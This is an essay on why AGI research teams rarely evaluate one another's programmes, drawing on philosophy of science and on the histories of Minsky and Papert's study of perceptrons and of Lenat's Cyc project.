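# Why AGI research teams rarely evaluate or join one another's programmes

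## What one AGI project must do to evaluate another

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that works across many domains instead of at one task. The term also covers research towards it. The founders of artificial intelligence wanted to build a "thinking machine" in the 1950s, but most researchers moved to narrower problems in the 1970s and 1980s. Those who kept the original goal later named it AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide last revised in February 2026, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2007) traces the present community to a 2006 book and a workshop of around 40 people that year. The participants agreed that researchers should study intelligence as a whole, but did not agree on what AGI is or how to reach it. Wang now describes thirteen active projects, with ChatGPT representing all large language models (systems that learn to produce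 text from very large collections of it), and finds that the projects rest on very different theories and techniques.

A team on one of these projects could borrow from, learn from or join any of the twelve others. To know whether it should, it would have to evaluate them, which is more work than it sounds.

### Three layers and five aims

An AGI project, in Wang's account, typically consists of a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a model that expresses the theory in symbols or mathematics, and an implementation of the model in software or hardware. Some of these parts may be much more developed than others. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical account of an ideal agent, rests on the theory that nearly every facet of intelligence amounts to pursuing goals, or maximising some utility. Its model combines decision theory, which determines how an agent should act when it knows the probabilities,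 with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which supplies probabilities when the agent does not know them. No computer can carry out the exact calculation, though a modified version, AIXItl, works within limits on time and program length. An evaluator can therefore check Hutter's proofs but cannot test AIXI itself. Anybody can test ChatGPT, but the description that Wang takes from OpenAI, its developer, concerns performance on examinations and benchmarks and contains no theory of intelligence.

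A project that only tested another's software could miss mistakes in the theory behind it. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 collection on the theoretical foundations of AGI, Wang and Goertzel argue that every project rests on some idea of what intelligence is, however practical its builders are, and that a technical remedy can rarely correct a theoretical mistake. They also concede that AGI researchers often mix their theory with details of architecture and engineering, so an outsider has to separate it out.

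The projects also have different aims. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang describes any agent, human or computer, by the sequences of its perceptions (P), internal states (S) and actions (A). Wang then distinguishes five aims according to what the computer must have in common with a person.

| Aim | What must resemble the human case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | All of P, S and A | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model of the brain's neocortex |
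| Behaviour | P and A, whatever happens inside | ChatGPT |
| Capability | The solutions to particular problems, at some moment | AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go |
| Function | The rule that turns one problem into one solution, as in reasoning or planning | Soar, a cognitive architecture (a fixed design of memories, processes and learning rules meant to support all of a mind's tasks) |
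| Principle | The rule that turns a lifetime of P into a lifetime of A | NARS, Wang's own reasoning system, which he designed to work with too little knowledge and too few resources |

Success at one of these aims need not count towards another. In Wang's example, a perfect simulation of a brain would not automatically behave like a person, since a person's body and experience also shape behaviour. Wang suggests that the five aims are like views of one mountain from different sides, and that a system designed from one view will differ from a system designed from another. He rejects both the idea that all the approaches lead to the same result and the idea that each team is working on one part of the same whole. Teams with different aims will therefore also disagree about benchmarks and milestones.

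Not everyone in the field accepts that the differences are so fundamental. In the collection that Wang and Goertzel edited, Goertzel and his co-authors argue that many architectures are compatible underneath and differ mostly in which parts of cognition they emphasise. Wang also has a stake in the classification because, as Stone (2020) observed in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, his paper argues for one definition and for NARS, the research project that goes with it. Still, the disagreement about aims also appears outside his classification. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, some people define AGI by benchmark scores, others by a system's internal workings, and others by its economic impact.

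### Is it true, is it worth pursuing, does it perform?

An evaluator can ask whether a rival's theory is true, whether it deserves further work, or whether the rival's system performs well. These questions need separate answers, because a system can perform well for reasons unrelated to its builders' theory, and a theory can deserve more work long before anyone has grounds to believe it.

Reading is the least demanding part of evaluating another project. In *Theories of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2012) proposed that a theory should be correct (fit what is known about human intelligence), concrete (give guidance on how to build a machine) and compact (have a simple structure). A reader can form a view on all three without running anything, but there is a lot to read. Wang's guide recommends two publications for each project, usually a short introduction and a detailed description, so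 a member of one project has twenty-four titles to read on the other twelve. The detailed description of OpenCog, an architecture that Goertzel leads, is a two-part book.

Reading another project's work is also difficult because the two projects may be incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure, as the side and diagonal of a square do. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend applied the term to scientific theories in 1962, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. Kuhn held that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a framework that guides research until a crisis and a rival displace it, and that the lack of a common measure between paradigms rules out certain kinds of comparison. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, calls this "incomparability, or limited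 comparability". The second description probably fits AGI better, since two systems with nothing else in common can sometimes attempt the same task. AGI projects may, for example, mean different things by "learning". In most machine learning, Wang points out, it means running a fixed procedure that produces a model for some problem. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, use the word for a process that follows no fixed procedure and depends on everything the system has met before. A machine learning researcher who reads that such a system "learns" will look for a training algorithm and a test score, and may conclude that the designers have neither.

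The next most demanding way to evaluate a project is to build its system. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson say that a straightforward way to evaluate a theory of cognition is to model it in an artefact and see whether the expected results appear. An outsider has to reimplement the system from its published description, without the authors' code, and make every decision that the description leaves open. Some researchers have timed such work for single machine-learning methods, which are far smaller than a whole architecture. A success is informative, but a failure is harder to interpret because the fault may lie in the theory, the model, the original software or the evaluator's copy.

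Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explained why such a failure is seldom decisive. He argued that we should judge research programmes, each of which is a series of theories with a common "hard core" that its researchers decline to give up (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016). A "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, the researchers change the belt and keep the core, and Lakatos thought this was often rational. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's mechanics, and he thought they were right to keep Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one. In an AGI project, the theory of intelligence belongs to the core and the memory size and control rules belong to the belt, so a team whose demonstration fails can always try a larger memory.

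By Lakatos's standard, a research programme is progressive if each new version predicts unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true; otherwise it is degenerating. The verdict can be wrong. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, judged that the programme attributing group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, the discovery of the Flynn effect, large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, put that programme ahead. Lakatos also declined to turn the standard into advice, and held that members of a degenerating programme may continue if they admit its failures. Feyerabend replied that a standard which never obliges anyone to stop is hard to tell from no standard at all, which is a serious objection for an AGI team deciding whether to change course.

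Testing at scale takes the most resources. The evaluator needs the system or a faithful copy, the hardware to run it, and a harness, which is the software that sets the system's prompts, memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. Wang (2010), in *The Evaluation of AGI Systems*, would add a theoretical analysis of each model's assumptions to any comparison with human intelligence. Some projects make central claims that cannot be tested until the system is complete. The designers of OpenCogPrime, the AGI design within OpenCog, hypothesise that it will reach human-level intelligence if somebody fully implements it and tests it on a reasonably sized network of computers. A weak result from half of the design would not refute that claim, so a rival who wanted to refute it would have to finish the system first.

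For most rivals, most of the time, the question a team can answer is therefore whether they are worth pursuing. The philosopher Larry Laudan separated this from the question of truth. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, while pursuing it means working to develop it, which one can do without believing it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) adds that pursuit tolerates weaker reasoning, such as analogy, and that several rival ideas can merit pursuit at once. A team can therefore judge a rival worth pursuing without judging against its own project. Laudan's rule was that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it has a higher rate of progress than any of its rivals, where progress means how effectively its theories solve problems over time. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (Von Eckardt, 1990) criticises the rule, using cognitive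 science as a test case. The rule is also awkward for AGI, because a team can apply it only after measuring every rival, and teams with different aims disagree about which problems count. *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* (Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer) offers a more modest pattern, in which it is rational for Y to pursue X if doing so serves the goals Z. On that pattern, Soar can be worth pursuing for a team that wants a full set of cognitive functions but not for one that wants to copy the cortex.

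### What an evaluation costs, and who pays

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, on whose work Duerr and Fischer base their approach, complained that there are overwhelmingly many hypotheses and that verifying each one is "so very costly in time, energy, and money".

Suppose a team of five has 60 person-months of labour a year. If one member spends three months evaluating a rival project by reading its main publications, rebuilding a central part and running a few tests, that takes 5% of the team's labour for the year. Evaluating ten rivals at the same depth would take half of it.

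The burden depends heavily on the team's size. A company with 500 researchers has 6,000 person-months a year, and the same ten evaluations would take 0.5% of them. A shortage of labour can explain why a university group does not study its rivals, but it is a much weaker explanation for a large laboratory.

Duerr and Fischer propose weighing the expected gain from pursuing an idea against its cost, and the same reasoning applies to the decision to evaluate. Let *p* be the chance that an evaluation produces a useful finding, *V* the value of that finding to the team, and *C* the cost. The team should evaluate when

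*p* × *V* > *C*.

In the invented example, *C* is three person-months. If the team sees a 5% chance of learning something useful from a rival, the finding would have to be worth more than 60 person-months, which is all the team's work for a year. At 30% it would have to be worth more than ten, and avoiding a single dead end might well save that much. Nobody can know these figures precisely, but the rule shows which factors affect the decision. A finding is useful only if the team would act on it, by borrowing a component, dropping a line of work or changing direction. If the team would carry on regardless, *V* is close to zero, and the team is right by its own standards not to look. An evaluation is worth more if it would inform the team whatever the result. Duerr and Fischer's example from physics is the search for the Higgs boson, where researchers expected to learn a great deal whether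 the Large Hadron Collider found the particle or excluded it.

A team can review all its rivals briefly before studying a few in depth. If the five-person team spent one person-week (about a quarter of a month) on each of its ten rivals, and then three person-months on each of the best two, it would use 8.5 person-months, or 14% of its year. The time saved depends on how well the team judges each rival in the first week, when prejudice can also influence its judgement most.

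The rule counts only what the evaluating team gains. A published evaluation is a public good, because one team's use of it leaves just as much for others and the evaluators cannot easily charge those who benefit. Suppose a reliable answer about one system takes three person-months to produce and is worth one person-month to each of ten teams. The teams would gain ten person-months in total, but each does better to wait for another to do the work, so the evaluation never happens. Splitting the work would solve the problem in principle, since each team would contribute only about a third of a person-month. But the teams would first have to agree on what to test and whom to trust with the testing, and an evaluator who competes with the assessed team for funding and students is not an obvious choice.

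Ignoring a rival project is therefore poor evidence of prejudice, because a researcher who has made a sensible estimate of *p* and moved on looks the same from outside. What researchers say about the project can help to distinguish the two cases. Someone short of time is entitled to say "I have not looked at it, and I doubt it would be worth the time", which is a judgement about pursuit. "It cannot work" is a claim about truth, and a person who has not read the theory has no grounds for it. Duerr and Fischer also require that the weights a person gives to costs and benefits in one case match that person's judgements in comparable cases. A researcher, even one short of time, fails this test by dismissing a rival for having only toy demonstrations while blaming a lack of funding when their own project has nothing better.

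## Minsky and Papert's study of perceptrons

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert spent far more time studying a rival programme than the three person-months in the example above. They began in 1963 and published their book in 1969, so even a quarter of their time would have come to 36 person-months. Both worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. The rival programme was Frank Rosenblatt's. He hoped to get intelligent behaviour from neural networks, which learn from examples and consist of many simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells.

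### Rosenblatt's machine and the claims for it

Rosenblatt published his first important papers on the perceptron in 1958, and a team at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory started building one, the Mark 1, with money from the US Navy's Office of Naval Research (ONR). *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes its design. A "retina" of 400 input units sent signals through fixed connections to 512 association units, each of which could receive signals from at most 40 inputs. The association units sent signals to eight output units through connections with adjustable strengths, called weights.

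Training consisted of showing the machine patterns and changing the weights whenever it gave a wrong answer. Rosenblatt claimed that this would always succeed in a finite number of steps if some setting of the weights could do the task. Minsky did not believe him at first. When the claim turned out to be correct, Minsky began to worry about the tasks that no setting could do.

In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the ONR presented the project to the press in Washington, using a simulation on an IBM computer. The simulation correctly judged whether a square was on the left or right of the field in 97 out of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The demonstration supported much less than that. A perceptron of this kind grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on the retina,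 so it could not have told squares from similar-sized triangles if both had appeared at random positions.

Rosenblatt later complained about the newspapers, although he himself had written in 1959 of a machine "capable of having original ideas". He was franker in his technical work. His 1962 book lists fifteen unsolved problems, and he considered two of them, separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations, the most baffling. Perceptrons were therefore already known to have limits when Minsky and Papert set out to prove where those limits lay.

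### From the quarrel to the book

Minsky had worked on neural networks before he turned to symbolic AI. He and Rosenblatt had attended the same New York high school, and their arguments at conferences became well known. In 1961 Minsky wrote that randomly connected perceptrons could probably never recognise patterns such as "figures having two separated parts". Papert, a mathematician who had studied learning with the psychologist Jean Piaget, arrived at MIT in 1963, already familiar with the subject. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert recalls that he and Minsky met at a conference where their papers on perceptron-like machines overlapped to an unlikely degree.

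After about three years, Minsky and Papert had proved several theorems and outlined a book. While writing it they found loose ends, and they delayed publication to deal with them. Their proof about connected figures alone took many months, and Papert says it took "years of struggle" to prove some of their conjectures or find serious flaws in them. They did not need access to Rosenblatt's laboratory because they were studying a mathematical definition of his machine. Few AGI projects have a definition precise enough to study in this way.

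### Four inequalities

The output unit of a perceptron is a threshold unit. It multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the results, and produces 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold *θ*, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, it produces 1 when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*.

If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit computes "and", since the sum exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are on. Exclusive-or is true when exactly one input is on. To compute it, the unit would have to meet four conditions.

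| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *θ* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *θ* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *θ* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is at least zero, 2*θ* is at least as large as *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*. This contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no amount of training can find them.

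One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. In Olazaran's example, this "hidden" unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it computes "and". The output unit receives each input with weight 1 and the hidden unit's output with weight −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
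| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Researchers knew all this well before Minsky and Papert's book. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks, and added that networks with several layers could compute any logical function. But nobody had a general rule for training the earlier layers.

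### Parity and connectedness

The machine in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) is more powerful than a bare threshold unit. Like the Mark 1, it has a layer of fixed units, which they call partial functions, between the retina and the output. A partial function that receives both inputs can serve as the hidden unit above, so the machine can compute exclusive-or on two inputs. But if one partial function could receive the entire retina, it could do any task alone. Minsky and Papert therefore had to restrict the partial functions to have a theory. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points that any of its partial functions depends on. They also studied diameter-limited perceptrons, in which each partial function covers only a small region of the retina.

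Some tasks need only a low order. A figure is convex unless it contains two points with a gap on the straight line between them, so partial functions that each check three points can test for convexity. Parity, deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even, is the worst case. It is exclusive-or extended to the whole retina, and at least one partial function must depend on all the points. On the Mark 1, an association unit would have needed all 400 inputs, ten times its maximum.

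The reason is symmetry. Suppose no partial function depends on more than *k* of the *n* points. Rearranging the points of a pattern does not change how many are active, so averaging the weighted sum over every possible rearrangement still gives the right answers. The averaged sum depends only on *m*, the number of active points, and is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. For parity, the polynomial must exceed the threshold at every odd *m* and stay at or below it at every even *m*, from 0 to *n*. It must therefore cross the threshold *n* times, which requires a degree of at least *n*, so *k* cannot be less than *n*.

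Connectedness means deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof for diameter-limited perceptrons uses a long figure that is in two pieces. A certain change at the left end joins the pieces, and so does a certain change at the right end, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. Let *S* be the weighted sum for the original figure, and let the two changes add *a* and *b* to it. No partial function covers both ends, so making both changes adds exactly *a* + *b*. A correct perceptron would need

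*S* ≤ *θ*, *S* + *a* > *θ*, *S* + *b* > *θ* and *S* + *a* + *b* ≤ *θ*.

The first two conditions imply that *a* is positive. *S* + *b* already exceeds the threshold, so *S* + *a* + *b* does too, and the last condition fails. If *S* is zero, these are the same four inequalities as for exclusive-or.

Perceptrons limited in order instead of diameter have the same difficulty. The order needed to recognise connectedness grows without limit as the retina grows, and on a grid of 100 by 100 points (with opposite edges joined) some partial functions must depend on many hundreds of points. Minsky and Papert also questioned the practical value of Rosenblatt's convergence theorem. A finite machine can find correct weights, where they exist, by trying every setting, so a useful theorem has to show how quickly the machine learns. They found geometric tasks on which the training time grows faster than exponentially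 with the size of the retina.

### Were these the right tests?

Bernard Widrow, who led another neural network project at Stanford, told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron narrowly enough to prove that it could not do anything. He said his own group was working with much more sophisticated networks, but that it had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with several adjustable layers and had never found a general method. His objection is a fair criticism of the book's title, but in practice people could reliably train only the simple machines.

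David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, made a better objection in 1970. He pointed out that people cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and that they struggle to see which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception, so these failings did not count against his machine. Minsky and Papert were comparing methods of computation, so it mattered to them that an ordinary serial computer can test connectedness with very little memory. The two sides accepted the same theorems but disagreed about what the machine was for, much as AGI teams with different aims do now.

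Block added that the simple perceptron was only ever a temporary step, and that Minsky and Papert had treated it as the final design. Their theorems could not settle whether more complicated networks deserved further work, and on that question they gave only an opinion. They saw no reason to suppose that the virtues of the simple perceptron would carry over to machines with many layers, and reported "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They considered confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem.

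The remark was wrong as a forecast, because in the 1980s researchers trained multilayer networks by back-propagation, which uses the error at the output to work out how to change the weights in every layer. But O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, is too harsh in calling it the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology, given what Minsky and Papert knew in 1969. Researchers who badly wanted to train such networks had failed, and Rosenblatt had listed the problem himself.

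Minsky and Papert replied to the revival in 1988 with a new edition. According to the guide *reading perceptron book*, they based it on the corrected 1972 printing and added a chapter about the later networks. Papert summarises their complaint with an example from *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the main book of the revival, in which a simulated network needed 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle to learn the four answers of exclusive-or. He and Minsky suggested that recent theories of neural networks might be "built on quicksand", because the demonstrations were small and nobody had shown that performance would last at realistic sizes. They were right that nobody had shown this, but networks have since grown enormously and kept improving. The large language models over which AGI researchers now argue are multilayer networks trained by back-propagation.

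### Motive and money

Papert admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research", and said that part of the drive came from seeing funds and effort go to misleading practical applications of neural networks. Minsky similarly told Olazaran that by 1965 network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", although the work did not seem to be going anywhere. Both sides depended on funding from US military agencies, so Minsky and Papert stood to gain if neural network research lost support.

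Papert nevertheless insisted that most of the motivation was scientific. He and Minsky wanted to know which tasks suit which machines, and he said that more than half of the book concerns surprising things that perceptrons can do. In his view, AI researchers wanted a single mechanism for all intelligence, so they read a study of what one mechanism could do as a judgement of whether it was any good. The positive theorems partly support him, but the tone of the 1969 introduction does not. In it, he and Minsky dismiss most writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value" and describe their own "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a misconception about holistic machines. Readers who concluded that they wanted the programme to stop did not misread them badly.

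Olazaran's evidence includes interviews he conducted in the United States in 1989 with people on both sides and with two former ONR officials. They were recalling events more than twenty years old, so their accounts need to be treated with some care. For example, Minsky told him that there had been "maybe thousands" of neural network projects in the early 1960s, whereas Minsky and Papert wrote of hundreds of projects and experiments in their 1969 book.

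Olazaran returned to the subject in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), and asked how a set of theorems about one class of machine came to count as proof that neural networks had no future. He attributes this "official" interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own authorities and its own system for allocating resources. He argues that researchers had not settled what the results meant, and that the revival of neural networks in the 1980s led people to rewrite the history again. The lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* list some of the resulting errors. For example, people turned the fact that no efficient learning algorithm was known for multilayer networks into the claim that none exists.

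Olazaran's thesis starts from the principle that evidence alone never ends a scientific controversy, so it cannot show that the evidence played a minor part in this one. Some of his own interviews suggest it played a larger part. Widrow, and Nils Nilsson of the neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), both told him they had been unable to train several layers and had moved to work that went better.

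### Did the book end the funding?

The SRI group and Widrow's group both changed course about three years before *Perceptrons* appeared. This timing is evidence against the common view, noted by the Open University, that the book ended the generous funding of Rosenblatt's approach. Money for the SRI group's network project ran out in 1966. The group then hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and built a mobile robot called Shakey. At about the same time, Widrow's group turned to adaptive filters, which later proved useful in antennas and modems.

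Rosenblatt kept going, but he also had trouble with money before 1969. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book because he was not offering a large practical benefit. Denicoff put ONR funding at $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. Richard O'Brien, who headed biological sciences at Cornell University, where Rosenblatt worked, said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until recently. He blamed the decline on the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the 1970 defence budget that limited support to research of direct military relevance. Their amounts are hard to reconcile, but neither man blamed Minsky and Papert.

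Symbolic AI also lost funding, which a book about perceptrons can hardly explain. The Open University says that the cuts affected almost every part of AI that relied on US government money, and Olazaran reports that robotics, including Shakey, lost much of its funding in the 1970s.

The book's arguments may still have done damage before it appeared. Minsky had been making many of them in public since the late 1950s, and had consulted for the SRI group a couple of times. The network researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that the criticism had a significant effect by the mid-1960s. They did not say how much of the decline it caused, and their own failures with multilayer networks would have discouraged them anyway. After 1969 the book probably made it harder to return to the subject, and by then few people could answer it. Rosenblatt spent his last years still working on Tobermory, a perceptron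 meant to see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in July 1971.

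## Cyc and the cost of changing direction

Douglas Lenat kept to one research programme for much longer than Rosenblatt did. He started Cyc in 1984, when he left Stanford University for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and he was still arguing for it when he died in 2023. Cyc (from "encyclopedia", pronounced "psych") is a store of common-sense knowledge that people enter by hand, with software that reasons from it. Research on scientists' careers suggests that changing direction has serious drawbacks even for people with no pride at stake, so such long commitment isn't necessarily stubbornness.

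### Why enter common sense by hand?

Lenat's reasons went back to his doctoral work on the Automated Mathematician. According to Hiltzik's *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (2001), the program started with 78 basic concepts and 243 rules of thumb, and searched for new concepts that its rules rated as interesting. It found division, for example, by looking for the inverse of multiplication. Eventually it ran out of promising concepts and fell back on elementary arithmetic. Lenat concluded from this program and its successor, Eurisko, that a computer needs to know a lot before it can learn much.

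Lenat thought language posed the same problem. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if we replace "feared" with "advocated", it means the demonstrators. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) argued that word statistics could not settle such cases, which are trivial for anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators. A computer would therefore need common sense to understand the texts from which it had to learn common sense.

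Lenat's solution was to write about a million axioms (statements that the system takes as given) by hand. He expected that from the mid-1990s the system could use them to learn more through reading and machine learning. He and his colleague Mary Shepherd started work "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative but to try". In terms of the evaluation rule, *p* × *V* > *C*, Lenat accepted a small *p* and a very large *C* because he thought *V* was enormous.

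### From surgeons to masons

Each piece of knowledge in Cyc is an assertion in a formal language that extends first-order predicate calculus, the standard logic for statements about objects and their relations. Lenat used occupations, of which Cyc contained about a thousand, to show how a few assertions can replace many. Entering "surgeons are rarely masons", "doctors are rarely plumbers" and so on would have taken about a million assertions. His team instead entered one general assertion, that two professions are likely to be independent unless one is a specialisation of the other, and then needed only about a thousand more, such as "surgeons are doctors" and "masons are builders".

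Suppose a user wants to know whether a surgeon is likely to be a mason. Cyc's inference engine, which draws conclusions, can look up both professions and find that surgeons are a kind of doctor and masons are a kind of builder. Neither profession is a kind of the other, so the general assertion applies and the answer is "probably not". If the user asks whether a surgeon is likely to be a doctor, the same steps give the opposite answer, because surgeons are a kind of doctor.

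Most assertions are true only by default. People can usually see each other's noses, for example, but not in total darkness. Lenat's team dealt with this by placing each assertion in one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. Cyc can contain both "vampires do not exist" and "Dracula is a vampire" because the second belongs to a fictional context. When the engine finds arguments both for and against a conclusion, it compares them. The team also gave up completeness, the guarantee that the engine will find every conclusion that follows from the assertions, in exchange for speed and a richer language.

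Some of this replaced earlier designs. The team at first attached a numerical certainty to every assertion, but dropped the scheme because dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. It also abandoned its first representation language and added the contexts later. Lenat advised builders of large systems to be willing to make fundamental changes. But he never gave up the idea that people must first supply common sense by hand, which was the hard core of the programme in Lakatos's sense.

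### Two thousand person-years

Lenat estimated that Cyc had taken a "person-century" of effort by 1995. Later estimates are much higher. The highest is in *Cyc*, a very critical essay that Liu calls an obituary for the project.

| Period | Source | Person-years | Money | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1995 | Lenat | 100 | not given | about 1 million |
| 1984–2001 | Hiltzik | 500 | $50 million | over 1.4 million |
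| First 40 years | Liu | 2,000 | $200 million | 30 million |

The jump between 1995 and 2001 is plausible, since the 2001 staff of 65 would have added 390 person-years in six years. The cost figures need more caution, because they may not be independent of the labour figures. Hiltzik's and Liu's figures both come to exactly $100,000 per person-year, as does the estimate of 600 person-years and $60 million in Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), so somebody probably calculated one column from the other.

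The number of assertions is a poor measure of progress. Lenat himself called it a red herring, because one good general assertion can replace a million specific ones.

### Reviewing the book

Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha described Cyc in a 1990 book, *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*. Three years later, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* gave the book unusually thorough coverage. dblp's *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 61* (1993) lists six reviews by seven people, including Drew McDermott and John Sowa. The reviews fill 90 pages, though the longest also covers a book on common-sense knowledge by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Guha and Lenat replied in 26 pages.

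Few AGI projects have received as much attention from their peers, but a book review can evaluate a project only to a limited extent. Elkan and Greiner (1993), in *Book Review*, examined the main decisions behind Cyc's language and discussed how to validate claims about the system's performance. Guha and Lenat's book gave reviewers little help with validation. Davis later complained that it was hard to read and described Cyc's architecture more than its contents. The dust jacket also credited Guha and Lenat with the second edition of an "Ontological Engineers Handbook", dated 1997. In their reply, they called this a publisher's joke that had surprised them, but said the field needed exactly that kind of handbook, which never appeared.

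The philosopher Jack Copeland also worked from the published descriptions. In *CYC*, he examined Guha and Lenat's treatment of four old problems: substance, causality, reasoning from inconsistent beliefs, and the frame problem (how to represent what stays the same when something happens). He found their solutions disappointing and doubted that the project's failure would teach anyone much. Guha and Lenat had said that failure might indicate whether symbolic AI was flawed, but Copeland replied that the project could fail simply because the task was too difficult, leaving its assumptions untested.

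### Two and a half hours with Cyc

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the few independent experts to question Cyc directly. Hiltzik dates his visit to 1984, but Stanford Magazine's date of 1994 must be right, because the project had barely begun in 1984. Pratt had two and a half hours with the system while a Cyc engineer supervised. He was impressed by demonstrations in which Cyc found inconsistencies between databases.

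Cyc did less well on common-sense questions. Pratt tried "Can people run?" and "How big is the Earth?", and recalled that the system seemed to get stuck searching for the relevant facts. "Cyc didn't know what it knew," he told Hiltzik. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, later told him that its programmers had fixed the fault.

Finney (2001), in *Re*, a mailing-list message about Hiltzik's article, summarised more of what Pratt had reported.

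| Present in Cyc | Missing from Cyc |
|---|---|
| Bread is food | Bread is not a drink |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
| The relative sizes of the planets | Their actual sizes |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

Pratt told Stanford Magazine that Cyc did not know "that you die without food". This can be reconciled with the second row if Cyc contained facts about hunger and about starvation but nothing to connect them. That would be a more serious fault than a missing fact, because general assertions were meant to produce conclusions that nobody had entered.

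Pratt had brought a list of questions, but according to Finney they were so obviously beyond the system that he barely started on the list. The session showed that a knowledge base with roughly half a million rules could fail on very ordinary subjects. However, a single short session cannot measure how much common sense Cyc had, especially when the visitor chooses the questions after seeing what the system can do.

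Cyc did better in a Pentagon exercise in 1998. About a dozen teams each received 300 pages of data to enter into their systems, followed by complicated strategic questions. Cycorp said that Cyc scored higher than all the other systems combined. Finney pointed out that this tested something else. The Cyc team had years of practice at entering and connecting facts, and questions about supplied data are a poor test of common sense that nobody has supplied. Another member of the mailing list suggested that Pratt create better measures of progress himself if he wanted them. But that would have taken Pratt months of work, mostly for other people's benefit.

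### What a proper evaluation would have taken

Davis eventually worked out what such an evaluation would involve. His own book, reviewed alongside Lenat's, shows that he was a well-informed outsider with a different approach to the subject. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis 2016) begins with the fact that Cyc had no particular task. One can test a translation program by having it translate something, but outsiders did not know which problems were fair tests of Cyc.

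Precision, the share of a system's assertions that are true, is the easiest measure. It would be close to 100% for Cyc because people wrote the assertions by hand. Recall, the share of all common-sense knowledge that the system contains, is the informative measure, but nobody can calculate it because nobody can list all common-sense knowledge. Newcomers also found Cyc hard to use and harder to inspect, so evaluators would have needed its developers' help.

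Davis proposed checking whether Cyc contained the knowledge for a given inference, whether its engine could draw the inference, and, if not, how much work a repair would take. He estimated that this would need four or five specialists for several months each, about as many part-time consultants, and around two months from someone at Cycorp. Five specialists working four months each would put in 20 person-months, a third of what the five-person team in the earlier example does in a year. Davis thought government or other funders might pay for it. His proposal was only a set of preliminary notes, and no evaluation on that scale seems to have followed.

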